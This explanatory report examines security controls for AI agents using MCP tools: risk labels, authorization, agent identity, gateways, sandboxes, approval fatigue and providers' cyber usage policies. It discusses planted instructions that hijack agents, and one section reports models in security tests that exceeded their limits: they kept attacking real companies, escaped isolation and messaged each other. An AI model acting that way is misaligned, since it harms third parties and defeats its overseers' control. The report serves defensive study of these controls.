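Clients must also treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use information that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

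Few clients make much use of risk labels. The blog post reports that many servers have no labels and that no client lets people filter tools by them. The closest feature in use is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users turn on.

When the post appeared, developers had five open proposals to extend the system. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one together, on labels for trust and sensitive data, after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. Another would add a broad set of labels for company policy and user interfaces. The other three would each add a single label (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`). An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic is discussing the proposals, but its charter limits it to recommendations. The July revision includes none of the five proposals.

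### Would an "offensive security tool" label work?

No proposal includes a label that marks a tool as useful for attacks. The maintainers' blog post includes questions for judging any new label, and they would be a reasonable test for this one too.

A company's AI application could hide labelled tools from everyone outside the security team, or show the target address and ask for confirmation before each scan. A model provider could treat the label as a reason to look more closely at the rest of the session. The existing labels don't support these uses.

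A risk label has to be true to be useful, and that is hard to ensure. Most attack tools are open source, so an intruder can take a labelled server and delete the label. If AI applications start blocking labelled tools, honest authors will also have a reason to leave the label off, and the remaining labels would mostly identify authors who had nothing to hide.

Choosing a default for unlabelled tools is also a problem. The existing labels can default to the worst case because doing so only adds an extra confirmation. If every unlabelled tool counted as offensive, weather and calendar tools would too, and people would soon ignore the warning. But if unlabelled tools counted as harmless, the easiest way to avoid the warning would be to leave the label off.

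Some of the tools most useful to an attacker, such as general-purpose tools that run commands, wouldn't qualify for a risk label. If the label covered them, it would end up on a large share of coding agents.

The label would work better if somebody other than the tool's author applied it. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a directory of servers could check labels against the source code, so that companies could base rules on them. An employer that allows only tools from such a directory would get a reliable label and could sensibly restrict the scanner to its testers. It could try this now without changing the standard, since MCP lets developers attach their own fields to a tool. The label would help employers manage their own staff and agents, but it would not help anyone detect an intruder who brings their own tools.

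### An attacker who runs both ends

Authorization protects a server's owner from people who have no right to use the server. GTG-1002's operators ran their own servers, so they had no reason to restrict their own access.

Such an attacker could even follow every rule by setting up an authorization server, logging in, approving their own request and issuing themselves a token that permits every action. The scanner would check the token correctly and run the scan. The attacker could also avoid the rules by having the agent run the scanner from a command line instead of through MCP.

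If MCP's official kits came with authentication and logging that were hard to turn off, some attackers might leave them on, but probably not for long. Many attackers are lazy or unskilled and, like the French-speaking activist, use frameworks that other people wrote. Once one person removes the checks from a framework and publishes the result, everyone who downloads it gets the altered version. Logs on an attacker's own computer are also of little use until the police seize it.

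The protocol's rules do constrain attackers who need to use someone else's server. These include anyone who steals another person's token, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did on a large scale. A token that works at only one server and expires within minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that works everywhere for a year. The rules also constrain anyone who wants to use a hosted scanner, because its operator can refuse them.

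A hosted scanner could go further with the existing rules. The July text allows a server to decide which scope a call needs based on that call's inputs. The security company could therefore define a scope for each customer's range of addresses and issue it only after the customer has proved that it owns them. A request to scan 203.0.113.10 would then fail unless the token covered that address. The token would enforce the limits agreed for a test, and the target's owner would have a say in what those limits were. The specification permits this but doesn't require it. Intruders would switch to scanners that don't require proof of ownership. The main benefits would be that the security company's own service was harder to abuse, and that a hijacked or mistaken agent couldn't use it to scan a supplier's network.

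### Mandatory authentication

If the maintainers made authorization compulsory, the clearest gain would be fewer of the open servers that the NSA warns about. An intruder who finds an open server can use its tools, often with the owner's credentials, and any investigation will lead back to the owner. Compulsory authorization would prevent this kind of access on compliant servers and give operators an account to suspend when somebody misuses a tool.

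OAuth confirms that a user can log in to an account, but not who that user is. Opening an account may require no more than an email address, and an intruder can open a new account or steal an existing one.

Requiring authorization would mostly burden small developers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement acknowledges that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Someone who shares a free weather server would have to run or rent an authorization server, publish metadata and make every user log in. Developers of small clients would need to keep a description of their program online or register with each authorization server separately. Existing clients that can't log in would lose access to servers they now use, which would undo some of the interoperability that made MCP popular.

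Requiring a login would disrupt local automation with almost no benefit. Nobody is present to approve a login page when a nightly script runs. The script could log in with a stored secret, but a program that has taken over the user's account can usually read that secret too. That program could also run the scanner without the server.

Most of the benefit of mandatory authorization would come from requiring it only for servers that anyone on the internet can reach and that do more than read public information. Model Context Protocol's guidance already strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data. Making this a rule would add fairly little work for the people who run such servers, because responsible operators already have a login system.

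### Signed tool definitions

A digital signature lets anyone check who produced a piece of data and whether it has changed since. If tool developers signed their tools' names, descriptions and inputs, a client could detect a definition altered on its way to the user, or a server impersonating a better-known one. The NSA recommends signing the messages themselves, with expiry times, so that an intruder can't alter a call or send it a second time.

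Signatures alone wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp trick, because the malicious server's author could have signed both the harmless description and the one that replaced it. The client would also need to record which version the user approved and require new approval when the description changed. Even then, the author could change the tool's code without changing its description.

Signed tool definitions would make it somewhat harder for attackers to use an honest person's agent in an attack. They do nothing against people who attack with their own tools, because those people can sign their own definitions or turn off the check.

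The burden of signing on developers depends on whose signatures clients accept. If clients accept any signature, a hobbyist needs only to create a key and look after it, but the signature shows little more than that the same person made both versions. If clients accept only signatures from a recognised authority, the signature means more, but somebody has to run that authority, and independent developers will need its approval. So far, developers have needed nobody's permission to use MCP, and losing that freedom would be a large sacrifice for a measure that well-organised attackers can ignore. Re-approval also has a drawback, because some servers change their tools often and people who see a prompt every day tend to click through it.

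### Verifiable agent identity

An MCP call includes the name of the client software, but whoever writes the client chooses that name. The new registration method, in which a client gives a web address that describes it, is better. However, Dissanayaka notes that this identifies the client without proving which particular agent is running, since every copy of the same program would give the same address.

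*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people mean by an agent's identity: the model, the agent's configuration, the running program, and the permission that a person or company has delegated to it. The technology for identifying a running program is the most mature. A company can give each program a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it runs, but the certificate can't guarantee what the program will do next. If the administrator's agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and scans another company's systems, its certificate remains valid.

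Delegation is the harder problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that each tool call should be traceable to a human who authorised it and stay within what that human delegated. An agent often divides a task among other agents, and each should receive less authority than the agent that delegated to it. OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a longer chain. They also list identity as outside MCP's scope by design.

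Current practice is a long way behind even the simple version. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% let agents share API keys. If five agents use one key, the scanner's log can't show which of them scanned the supplier. Giving each agent its own identity would fix that and let the company shut down one agent without stopping the others. For an organisation that runs agents honestly, separate identities are probably the most valuable of the three measures.

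Certificates would do much less to stop intruders. An attacker can issue certificates to their own agents as easily as tokens, and only someone who requires a certificate from a trusted issuer would reject them. The operator of a hosted scanner could require one, but the target usually can't, because a port scan arrives as ordinary network traffic that carries nothing from the MCP call. The target would have to refuse all traffic without a known identity, which would shut out most of its legitimate visitors.

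Hobbyists would again be at a disadvantage because they have no employer to vouch for their agents. Interoperability is a problem even for large companies. Otsuka and colleagues found that the identity products now on sale use incompatible credentials and trust different issuers, so one company may not recognize an agent that another has verified. If MCP required one of these systems now, it would probably be the wrong one. An optional field that works with any of them would be safer, and a scanner's operator could still refuse callers that leave it blank.

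## Permissions, gateways and isolation where agents run

An organisation that runs its own agents can enforce controls that MCP leaves optional. It knows which addresses it owns and who works in its security team, and it can put checks between an agent and everything the agent might reach. Suppose the administrator's employer has set up such checks, and the administrator again asks an agent to scan 203.0.113.10.

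### One call through the controls

Operators can limit an agent's access before it receives any requests. Under the principle of least privilege, every person and program gets only the access its job requires. An agent that scans networks, for example, might be allowed to call the port scanner but not to send email, read the file server or test passwords. The NSA advises operators to block a server's access to any files and internal networks it doesn't need. It cites, among other examples, GitHub's MCP server, which could act on all of a user's code repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private code into a public repository.

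The call then goes to the gateway, which compares the caller, the tool and the inputs with the company's policy. The NSA recommends checking that inputs have the right format and fall within expected ranges, so a well-formed request to scan someone else's address should fail. The company shouldn't assume that the server behind the gateway will catch a mistake. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools with no authentication.

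If the policy marks a call as risky, the gateway holds it until a person approves. An approved call runs in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files, programs and the network. *AGENTBOUND* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox for MCP servers. Each server gets a list of permissions, much like an Android app, and the sandbox blocks anything not on the list. The researchers generated lists automatically for popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written, so someone still has to check the generated lists. The sandbox added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

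Next, a firewall drops traffic to addresses that the company hasn't approved. For web connections, the NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods. These limits matter most when an agent can run code, because it can write its own port scanner and run it without sending a tool call that the gateway could refuse.

The gateway also writes a log entry. Besides the inputs and identities, the NSA suggests recording a hash of the result where feasible, and sending the logs to the company's existing security monitoring. If the agent had tried to scan a supplier's machine, the entry might look like this:

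```text
2026-12-04T10:15:02Z user=admin1 agent=netcheck tool=scan_ports
target=198.51.100.7 decision=deny reason=target-outside-range
```

The security team should investigate a denial like this one even though the scan never ran. The agent may have followed a planted instruction, and its next attempt may use a tool that the policy allows.

### A policy for one address range

The policy below lets the security team's agent scan the company's 256 addresses and do nothing else. The syntax is invented.

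```yaml
default: deny

gateway:
  - tool: scan_ports
    allowed_users: security-team
    target_within: 203.0.113.0/24
    ask_a_person_if: ports beyond 1-1024
    max_calls_per_hour: 60
    log: [user, agent, inputs, decision, result_hash]

network:
  agent_sandbox:   [gateway, model-provider]
  scanner_sandbox: [203.0.113.0/24]
```

The first line blocks every tool that the policy doesn't mention, including any installed later. The `target_within` line needs careful programming because a target can be a hostname instead of an IP address, and the hostname's owner could point it at a different machine after the gateway has checked it. The gateway should therefore reject hostnames, or look up the IP address once and pass only that address to the scanner. Larger scans need approval because they can disrupt old equipment.

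The network rules deliberately repeat part of the gateway rule. The agent can't scan anything directly because its sandbox can reach only the gateway and the model provider. If the gateway rule contains a mistake, the firewall around the scanner still blocks access to the supplier's network.

The policy also has to be kept up to date, since a scan of a new office will fail until someone adds the office's addresses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

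A permitted scan can still do harm. If hijacked, this agent could map the company's own network for an intruder, although it has few ways to send the map out. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a policy grants.

### Deciding by role, task or effect

The scanner is an easy case because a gateway can decide most of its requests by checking a short list of addresses. Much of the work people give to agents has no such list, and researchers disagree about what a gateway should base its decisions on.

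Access controls traditionally grant permissions according to the user's role. Wei and Xiong argue that roles suit agents poorly because role-based permissions rely on the user's software behaving predictably, while an agent chooses its own steps. For example, a "security tester" role that permits scanning would let an agent scan a supplier's network as well as the company's own.

Adding a strict list of permitted inputs (an allowlist) fixes that but can block legitimate tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway based on the caller's identity on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work while reading material that contains planted instructions. With a strict allowlist, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models already resisted every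 attack without the gateway, so on this test it reduced task completion without improving security.

More detailed rules can prevent violations without blocking legitimate tasks. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a gateway that also checked who owned each resource and whether an approval had already been used prevented 18 violations and allowed all 25 legitimate tasks to finish, while a blanket refusal policy allowed only 14.

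A gateway can also decide which tools to allow based on the user's request. In the simplest version, a model reads the request and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calculates that this filter cut attack success to 6.5% on 76 AgentDojo tasks, with no loss of ordinary work. But *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that, with another model, AgentDojo's tool filter reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%. A company therefore has to test such a filter on its own work rather than rely on published scores.

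*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that tries to limit an agent to exactly what was requested. The gateway turns the request into a short-lived certificate that names the permitted actions, resources and limits, then checks each call against it. For example, a request to scan 203.0.113.10 would produce a certificate for one action and one address. The certificate can reduce the agent's existing permissions but never extend them.

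No unsafe action ran in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, but 40 reached the draft stage, where a tired reviewer might approve them. None of the 108 ordinary trials finished without review. The weak point was how the models interpreted requests. Three open-weight models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right resource only 18% to 58% of the time. For a scan, the resource is the target, so these models would often recognize a scan request but choose the wrong machine. A fixed list of the company's addresses is much more reliable than a model's reading of the target.

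*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) controls an agent's actions according to their effects. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and monitors the files and network traffic that cross the machine's boundary, so tool calls and scripts the agent wrote go through the same checks. Rules settle the clear cases. In unclear cases, KAIROS saves the agent's changes to a temporary copy and lets it continue, and a second model or a person decides those cases later.

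In one example, a web guide tells the agent to install a small program that runs whenever the user commits code, which might be normal setup. When the program runs and tries to send out a private key, KAIROS blocks the transmission and discards the program. Waiting like this suits attacks whose individual steps look routine, as GTG-1002's did. It wouldn't help much with a port scan, because nobody can take back a packet once it is sent, and the agent needs the reply before it can continue.

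Some systems combine these approaches. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks the agent's stated purpose and where important inputs came from. Its banking policy requires the recipient of a payment to come from a trusted source, such as the user's instruction, and each approval covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds. The same rule about sources would stop a scan of an address that appeared only on a web page, but it would also hamper honest testers, who often discover new machines as they work.

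| System | Main basis for decisions | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang | The user's task | 306 trials on invented tasks, three models | 0 of 198 ran; 40 became drafts | 0 of 108 without review; 36 became drafts |
| KAIROS | Effect | AgentDojo | 2.7%, down from 47.0% | 85.1%, against 82.7% without it |
| AgentCap | Stated purpose and source of inputs | AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054) | None with GPT-5.4 | Under attack, within 4.18 percentage points of the unprotected agent |

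Much of KAIROS's result comes from holding unclear actions for later. When Hempel and colleagues instead made it refuse everything the rules didn't clearly allow, it stopped about as many attacks as before but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

Fixed rules add almost no delay. KAIROS takes about two milliseconds per file or network operation, plus the second model's response time when that model has to decide. Zhu and Wang's gateway handled 95% of requests in under half a millisecond when it used ready-made certificates. When a model wrote the certificates, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 3.8 to 17.6 seconds, depending on the model. *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven MCP gateways and found that those with a hierarchy of tools resisted planted instructions markedly better than those with one flat list. Gateways with flat lists were faster with few tools but steadily slowed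 as the number grew.

Low attack scores can hide some failures. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written company policies into gateway rules, and with one model the attack rate on the banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to people the customer had paid before, and the benchmark didn't count those as attacks. An attacker could similarly pick any target on the scanner's approved list. These benchmarks mainly test planted text, so they provide little evidence of how well the designs restrain a dishonest employee.

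*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses one of these weaknesses by judging combinations of calls. Its rules might allow an agent to read a sensitive file or to contact an outside server, but refuse the connection if the agent has already read the file. The full set of rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, and accuracy fell substantially without the rules on combinations. The test was small, but it supports the evidence from Anthropic's banned accounts that the sequence of actions is more informative than any single tool.

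### Approval fatigue

Human approval is useful because a person might notice a danger that no rule covers, but users may approve actions without checking them carefully. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

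Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, a research company changed the command in one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have made little difference.

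Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people are with a database their company depends on. But the low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during each session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The classifier also blocks some safe commands. Anthropic reported a rate of about 0.4% on real traffic in its article on how it built the classifier. One customer, Gusto, had at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions, but those could include both correct and mistaken denials.

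Companies can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often and on larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably just bad, but people had clearly read them. The administrator could approve one plan to scan the company's range that afternoon and leave the individual calls to the gateway.

Employers also need settings that staff can't turn off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

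### When models under test attacked real systems

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found that models in their security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. The people running the tests had a legitimate purpose and permission to use the models, and no outsider had hijacked the agents.

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases below, and a later Anthropic assessment adds the fourth.

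| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software; 15 real systems ran it | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
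| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

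None of the four prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. This mattered because Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Stating the scope of a test takes almost no effort, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But the Mythos 5 results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

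A technical report by OpenAI explains that the company had isolated its agents from the internet, but they could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for each other. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

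According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to looking for a solution. Difficult tasks made this behaviour more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An agent with an impossible task needs a time limit and a way to report failure.

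OpenAI also had warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research environment. Staff traced it to the test but let the test continue. An outage led to a clean-up in early July, and security tests resumed on July 7. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came on July 19, after the break-in. The company has since added two separate layers of network controls and removed the package service from the research environment.

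Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's. This fits Anthropic's incidents, since closing the open connection would have prevented them. OpenAI's case is harder, because the agents escaped through a service they were supposed to use. In the example policy, the agent can reach both the gateway and the scanner, so a flaw in either could give it a way out. The company should enforce its firewall rules on separate equipment that neither of them can change.

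An agent cannot be fully isolated when its task requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. In a test like that, the operator needs to restrict which systems the agent can contact.

The company should also check an agent's actions without relying on its explanations, for example with a firewall that checks only the destination address. Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of its three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to wrongly treat the targets as simulated.

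All these models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But penetration testers do ask for attacks, so their agents are the closest everyday equivalent. Checking a tester's identity and contract wouldn't have prevented any of these incidents. A network rule that allows connections only to the addresses in the contract would restrict the tester's agent even if it misunderstood its task.

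### Which attackers these controls reach

These controls work best when the organisation running the agent wants them to work. An attacker who hijacks the administrator's agent can scan the company's addresses but not the supplier's. An ordinary employee has no access to the scanner, and a member of the security team can't use it against a former employer.

Insiders who manage the controls are harder to restrain. An administrator who can edit the policy can add any address to it, so a second person should approve changes, and the logs should go to a system the administrator can't alter. Staff might also run agents that bypass the gateway. The company's firewall can block those agents on the company network but not on an employee's home connection.

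An attacker who runs their own installation, as GTG-1002's operators did, can leave these controls out. The controls still help organisations that such an attacker targets. An intruder will find fewer agents with broad permissions to take over, and limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to extract stolen data.

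## Usage policies and tool directories: where providers draw the line

An attacker can leave gateways and sandboxes out of their own installation, but anyone who signs up for a commercial model has to accept the provider's usage policy. The policy is a contract and does not prevent misuse by itself, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account and describes the behaviour that its filters and staff screen for.

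### The written rules

Anthropic (2025) added a section on computer attacks to its usage policy, effective September 15, 2025, citing new risks from its agentic tools. The current *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It prohibits finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, building automated tools to compromise many systems without authorization, and creating malware or ransomware.

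The same section exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or operates, or whose owner has agreed to the work. It also exempts work within the scope of a bug-bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays for what they find. The work must still be legal.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, address attacks in a single clause, which bans users from damaging or breaking into systems and property that belong to someone else. The ban covers "malicious or abusive cyber activity". A separate Cyber Abuse Policy gives the details, and customers must accept it if they want looser safeguards for security work. OpenAI's ban extends to dual-use work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

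The last phrase would cover an administrator's agent that follows a link to a supplier's system and scans that too, even though nobody meant harm. Anthropic achieves much the same result by making users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools. Its wording has no exception for an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids content that facilitates phishing or malware, disruption of other people's infrastructure, or evasion of safety filters. The clause doesn't mention authorization. Google announced exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, but a paid test of a client's network isn't clearly any of these. Individual Google products can have stricter rules. For example, Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* bars customers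 from using AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and refines code, to write automated exploitation scripts.

The owner's permission is a poor test for government use, because intelligence agencies break into systems whose owners would refuse it. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions in contracts with some government customers. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. The public policies alone therefore don't determine what a government customer may do.

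### From ransomware to patching

Anthropic gives the clearest account of how a provider sorts security work in its description of the classifiers, or automatic detectors, that screen requests to Claude Fable 5. Some work is always prohibited, including ransomware, other malware, denial-of-service attacks and techniques for hiding from security software. Anthropic says it prohibits these because they help attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evasion techniques, but considers the potential harm too high to allow them.

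Dual-use work includes penetration testing, developing exploits and moving between machines inside a network. Professionals do this work every day, and its legitimacy depends on who does it and who authorized it. Fable 5 is meant to block it regardless, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Anthropic classes scans of publicly accessible systems as lower risk. It expects the classifiers to allow many of these requests, though they also block a large fraction as a safety margin.

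Ordinary work, such as patching known flaws, analysing logs and configuring firewalls, should be allowed, as should taking malware apart to see how it works.

Searching for unknown vulnerabilities doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, and to refuse to look for those that only Fable could find. The boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. Comparing Fable with other models is a sensible way to measure how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, but the rule is awkward for a developer checking a program, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until they have found it.

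OpenAI draws similar lines. Its *Cyber Safety*, written for an early 2026 model, treats credential theft as clearly malicious but penetration testing, malware analysis and large-scale scanning as dual-use. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the generally available version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real.

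The table shows how each company's rules apply to five tasks. "Verified access" means looser safeguards for users who have proved their identity and that they do security work. Daybreak Red is the more permissive level of OpenAI's verified access.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's security clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one's own code | Open to everyone | Open to everyone | Not restricted |
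| Scanning one's own company's public addresses | Permitted, though Fable 5 may block it | Permitted; large-scale scanning counts as dual-use | Not restricted unless it disrupts a service |
| Writing an exploit to confirm a flaw in one's own product | Permitted, but needs verified access | Permitted, but needs Daybreak Red | Not mentioned; AlphaEvolve's own rules bar exploitation scripts |
| Testing a client's network under contract | Permitted, but needs verified access and a separate approval for client work | Permitted with the client's explicit authorization, but needs Daybreak Red | Not mentioned; the ban on disruption has no exception for consent |
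| Writing ransomware for an attack | Prohibited | Prohibited as malicious activity, though not by name | Prohibited as malware |

A model can refuse a task that the usage policy permits. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule, so an administrator may have done nothing wrong if Fable 5 refuses their scan.

Even ransomware is harder to classify when it has no real victim. A company might want imitation ransomware that encrypts only test files, to check whether its backups work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* kept ransomware code blocked even for approved professionals. The newer rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, instead ban extortion and the mass destruction of data for everyone, and let approved red teams (groups that imitate attackers) develop offensive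 tools. These rules might allow the company's imitation ransomware, but they leave this unclear.

### The provider has only the user's word

The rules for dual-use work depend on whether the user has permission, which the provider can't see. GTG-1002's operators exploited this by claiming to be testing for security firms. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) notes that a request to explain how an attacker would steal login tokens looks identical whether the person asking is writing a detection rule or an attack. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the threat activity it saw was in a "gray zone", where requests such as modifying code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

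Anthropic also bans any request in which the user states a malicious intent, whatever their level of access. This rule is easy to apply, but it catches only attackers who state their purpose.

A customer's claim of permission has some value even when the provider can't verify it, because the provider can still compare it with the agent's tool calls. For example, a customer might claim to be testing one client while the agent scans thirty unrelated companies. An attacker can avoid this contradiction by using a separate account for each target, but that takes more work and leaves more accounts for the provider to find.

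### Evidence that could support the claim

Providers have started to ask applicants for evidence as well as a description of their work. In May 2026, AppSec Santa described Anthropic's application as a form on which applicants explained their defensive work and promised to avoid a list of prohibited uses. Under the October rules, a small testing firm that wants access for offensive work must show that it has been registered for at least a year and has public information about its services. It also needs two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

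These documents show that the firm tests systems professionally, but not that the owner of 203.0.113.10 has agreed to a test this week. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation is the applicant's promise about future tests. Several kinds of evidence could tie permission to a particular target, but each has weaknesses.

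A provider could check that a user controls a domain by giving them a random code to publish in its DNS records, the public entries that connect a name to an address. An outsider normally can't edit those records, so the proof is hard to fake directly. But an intruder could register a new domain, point it at the victim's machine, and prove control of that domain. The provider would also need to check the machine's address, for example by asking the user to place the code on the machine itself, though an intruder who has already broken into the machine could do that too.

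Domain checks would also exclude honest testers. A consultant can't edit the client's domain records, and a machine on an internal network may have no public name. In some exercises only a few managers know that a test is under way, and a new record could alert the staff whose reactions they want to observe. Many companies also rent their websites from a hosting firm, so a company that controls its domain may not have the right to attack the servers behind it.

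A good signed testing agreement names the systems, the dates and the person who approved the test, which is information the provider lacks. But it is easy to forge. An attacker can edit an old contract or set up a company to play the client. Even if the signature is genuine, the reviewer has to find out whether the signer had authority over the systems. Redaction protects the client's secrets but removes details the reviewer would need to check. The best check is to contact the client through an address the reviewer found independently, but that takes time, and some contracts forbid the tester from revealing who the client is. An employee who tests their own company's network may have no contract to show.

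A bug-bounty scope lists the systems that an owner has publicly given permission to test, so the provider can check a target against it without trusting a document from the user. The provider has to get the list from the owner or a reputable platform, because an attacker could publish a fake programme that includes somebody else's systems. The larger problem is that anyone can cite a genuine scope, including an intruder. The permission usually covers finding and reporting a flaw but not using it to steal data, and the provider can't tell at the start which the user will do. Relying on published scopes would also exclude tests for organisations that have no programme or run a private one.

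Most criminals would find it hard to get past a domain check repeated for each test and combined with a call to the client. This process would be far too slow for an administrator who wants to scan one machine that morning, but more reasonable for a month-long test of a bank.

A provider that had verified a list of addresses could check every scan's target against that list, because the provider receives the tool call's inputs. Anthropic's published application requirements don't include a list of targets. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that approved access doesn't set the scope of a test, and that developers should check each proposed tool call against the approved scope before running it. An honest firm can run this check at its gateway, but a dishonest tester would skip it. A provider that checked targets itself would still miss some scans, because an agent that runs code can read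 its targets from a file that never appears in the call.

### What directories check before listing a server

Providers can also decide which tools to promote. A directory is a catalogue where people find MCP servers and connect them to their AI application. The official MCP Registry, which is open to developers generally, requires a server's publisher to prove that it owns its domain, using a DNS record or a file at a standard location on the website. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company. The check doesn't cover what a tool is for, so someone publishing a port scanner can pass it as easily as someone publishing a weather service.

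Anthropic doesn't require that proof for its own Connectors Directory, which serves all of Claude's applications. An automatic scan checks each submitted server against the directory's rules, and by default the server then appears with a "Community" label. Anthropic may give servers that look especially useful a slower review, in which staff test whether each tool works. Servers that pass get a "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that this review is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. The WhatsApp server that replaced its harmless description with a malicious one could have passed such a review before the change.

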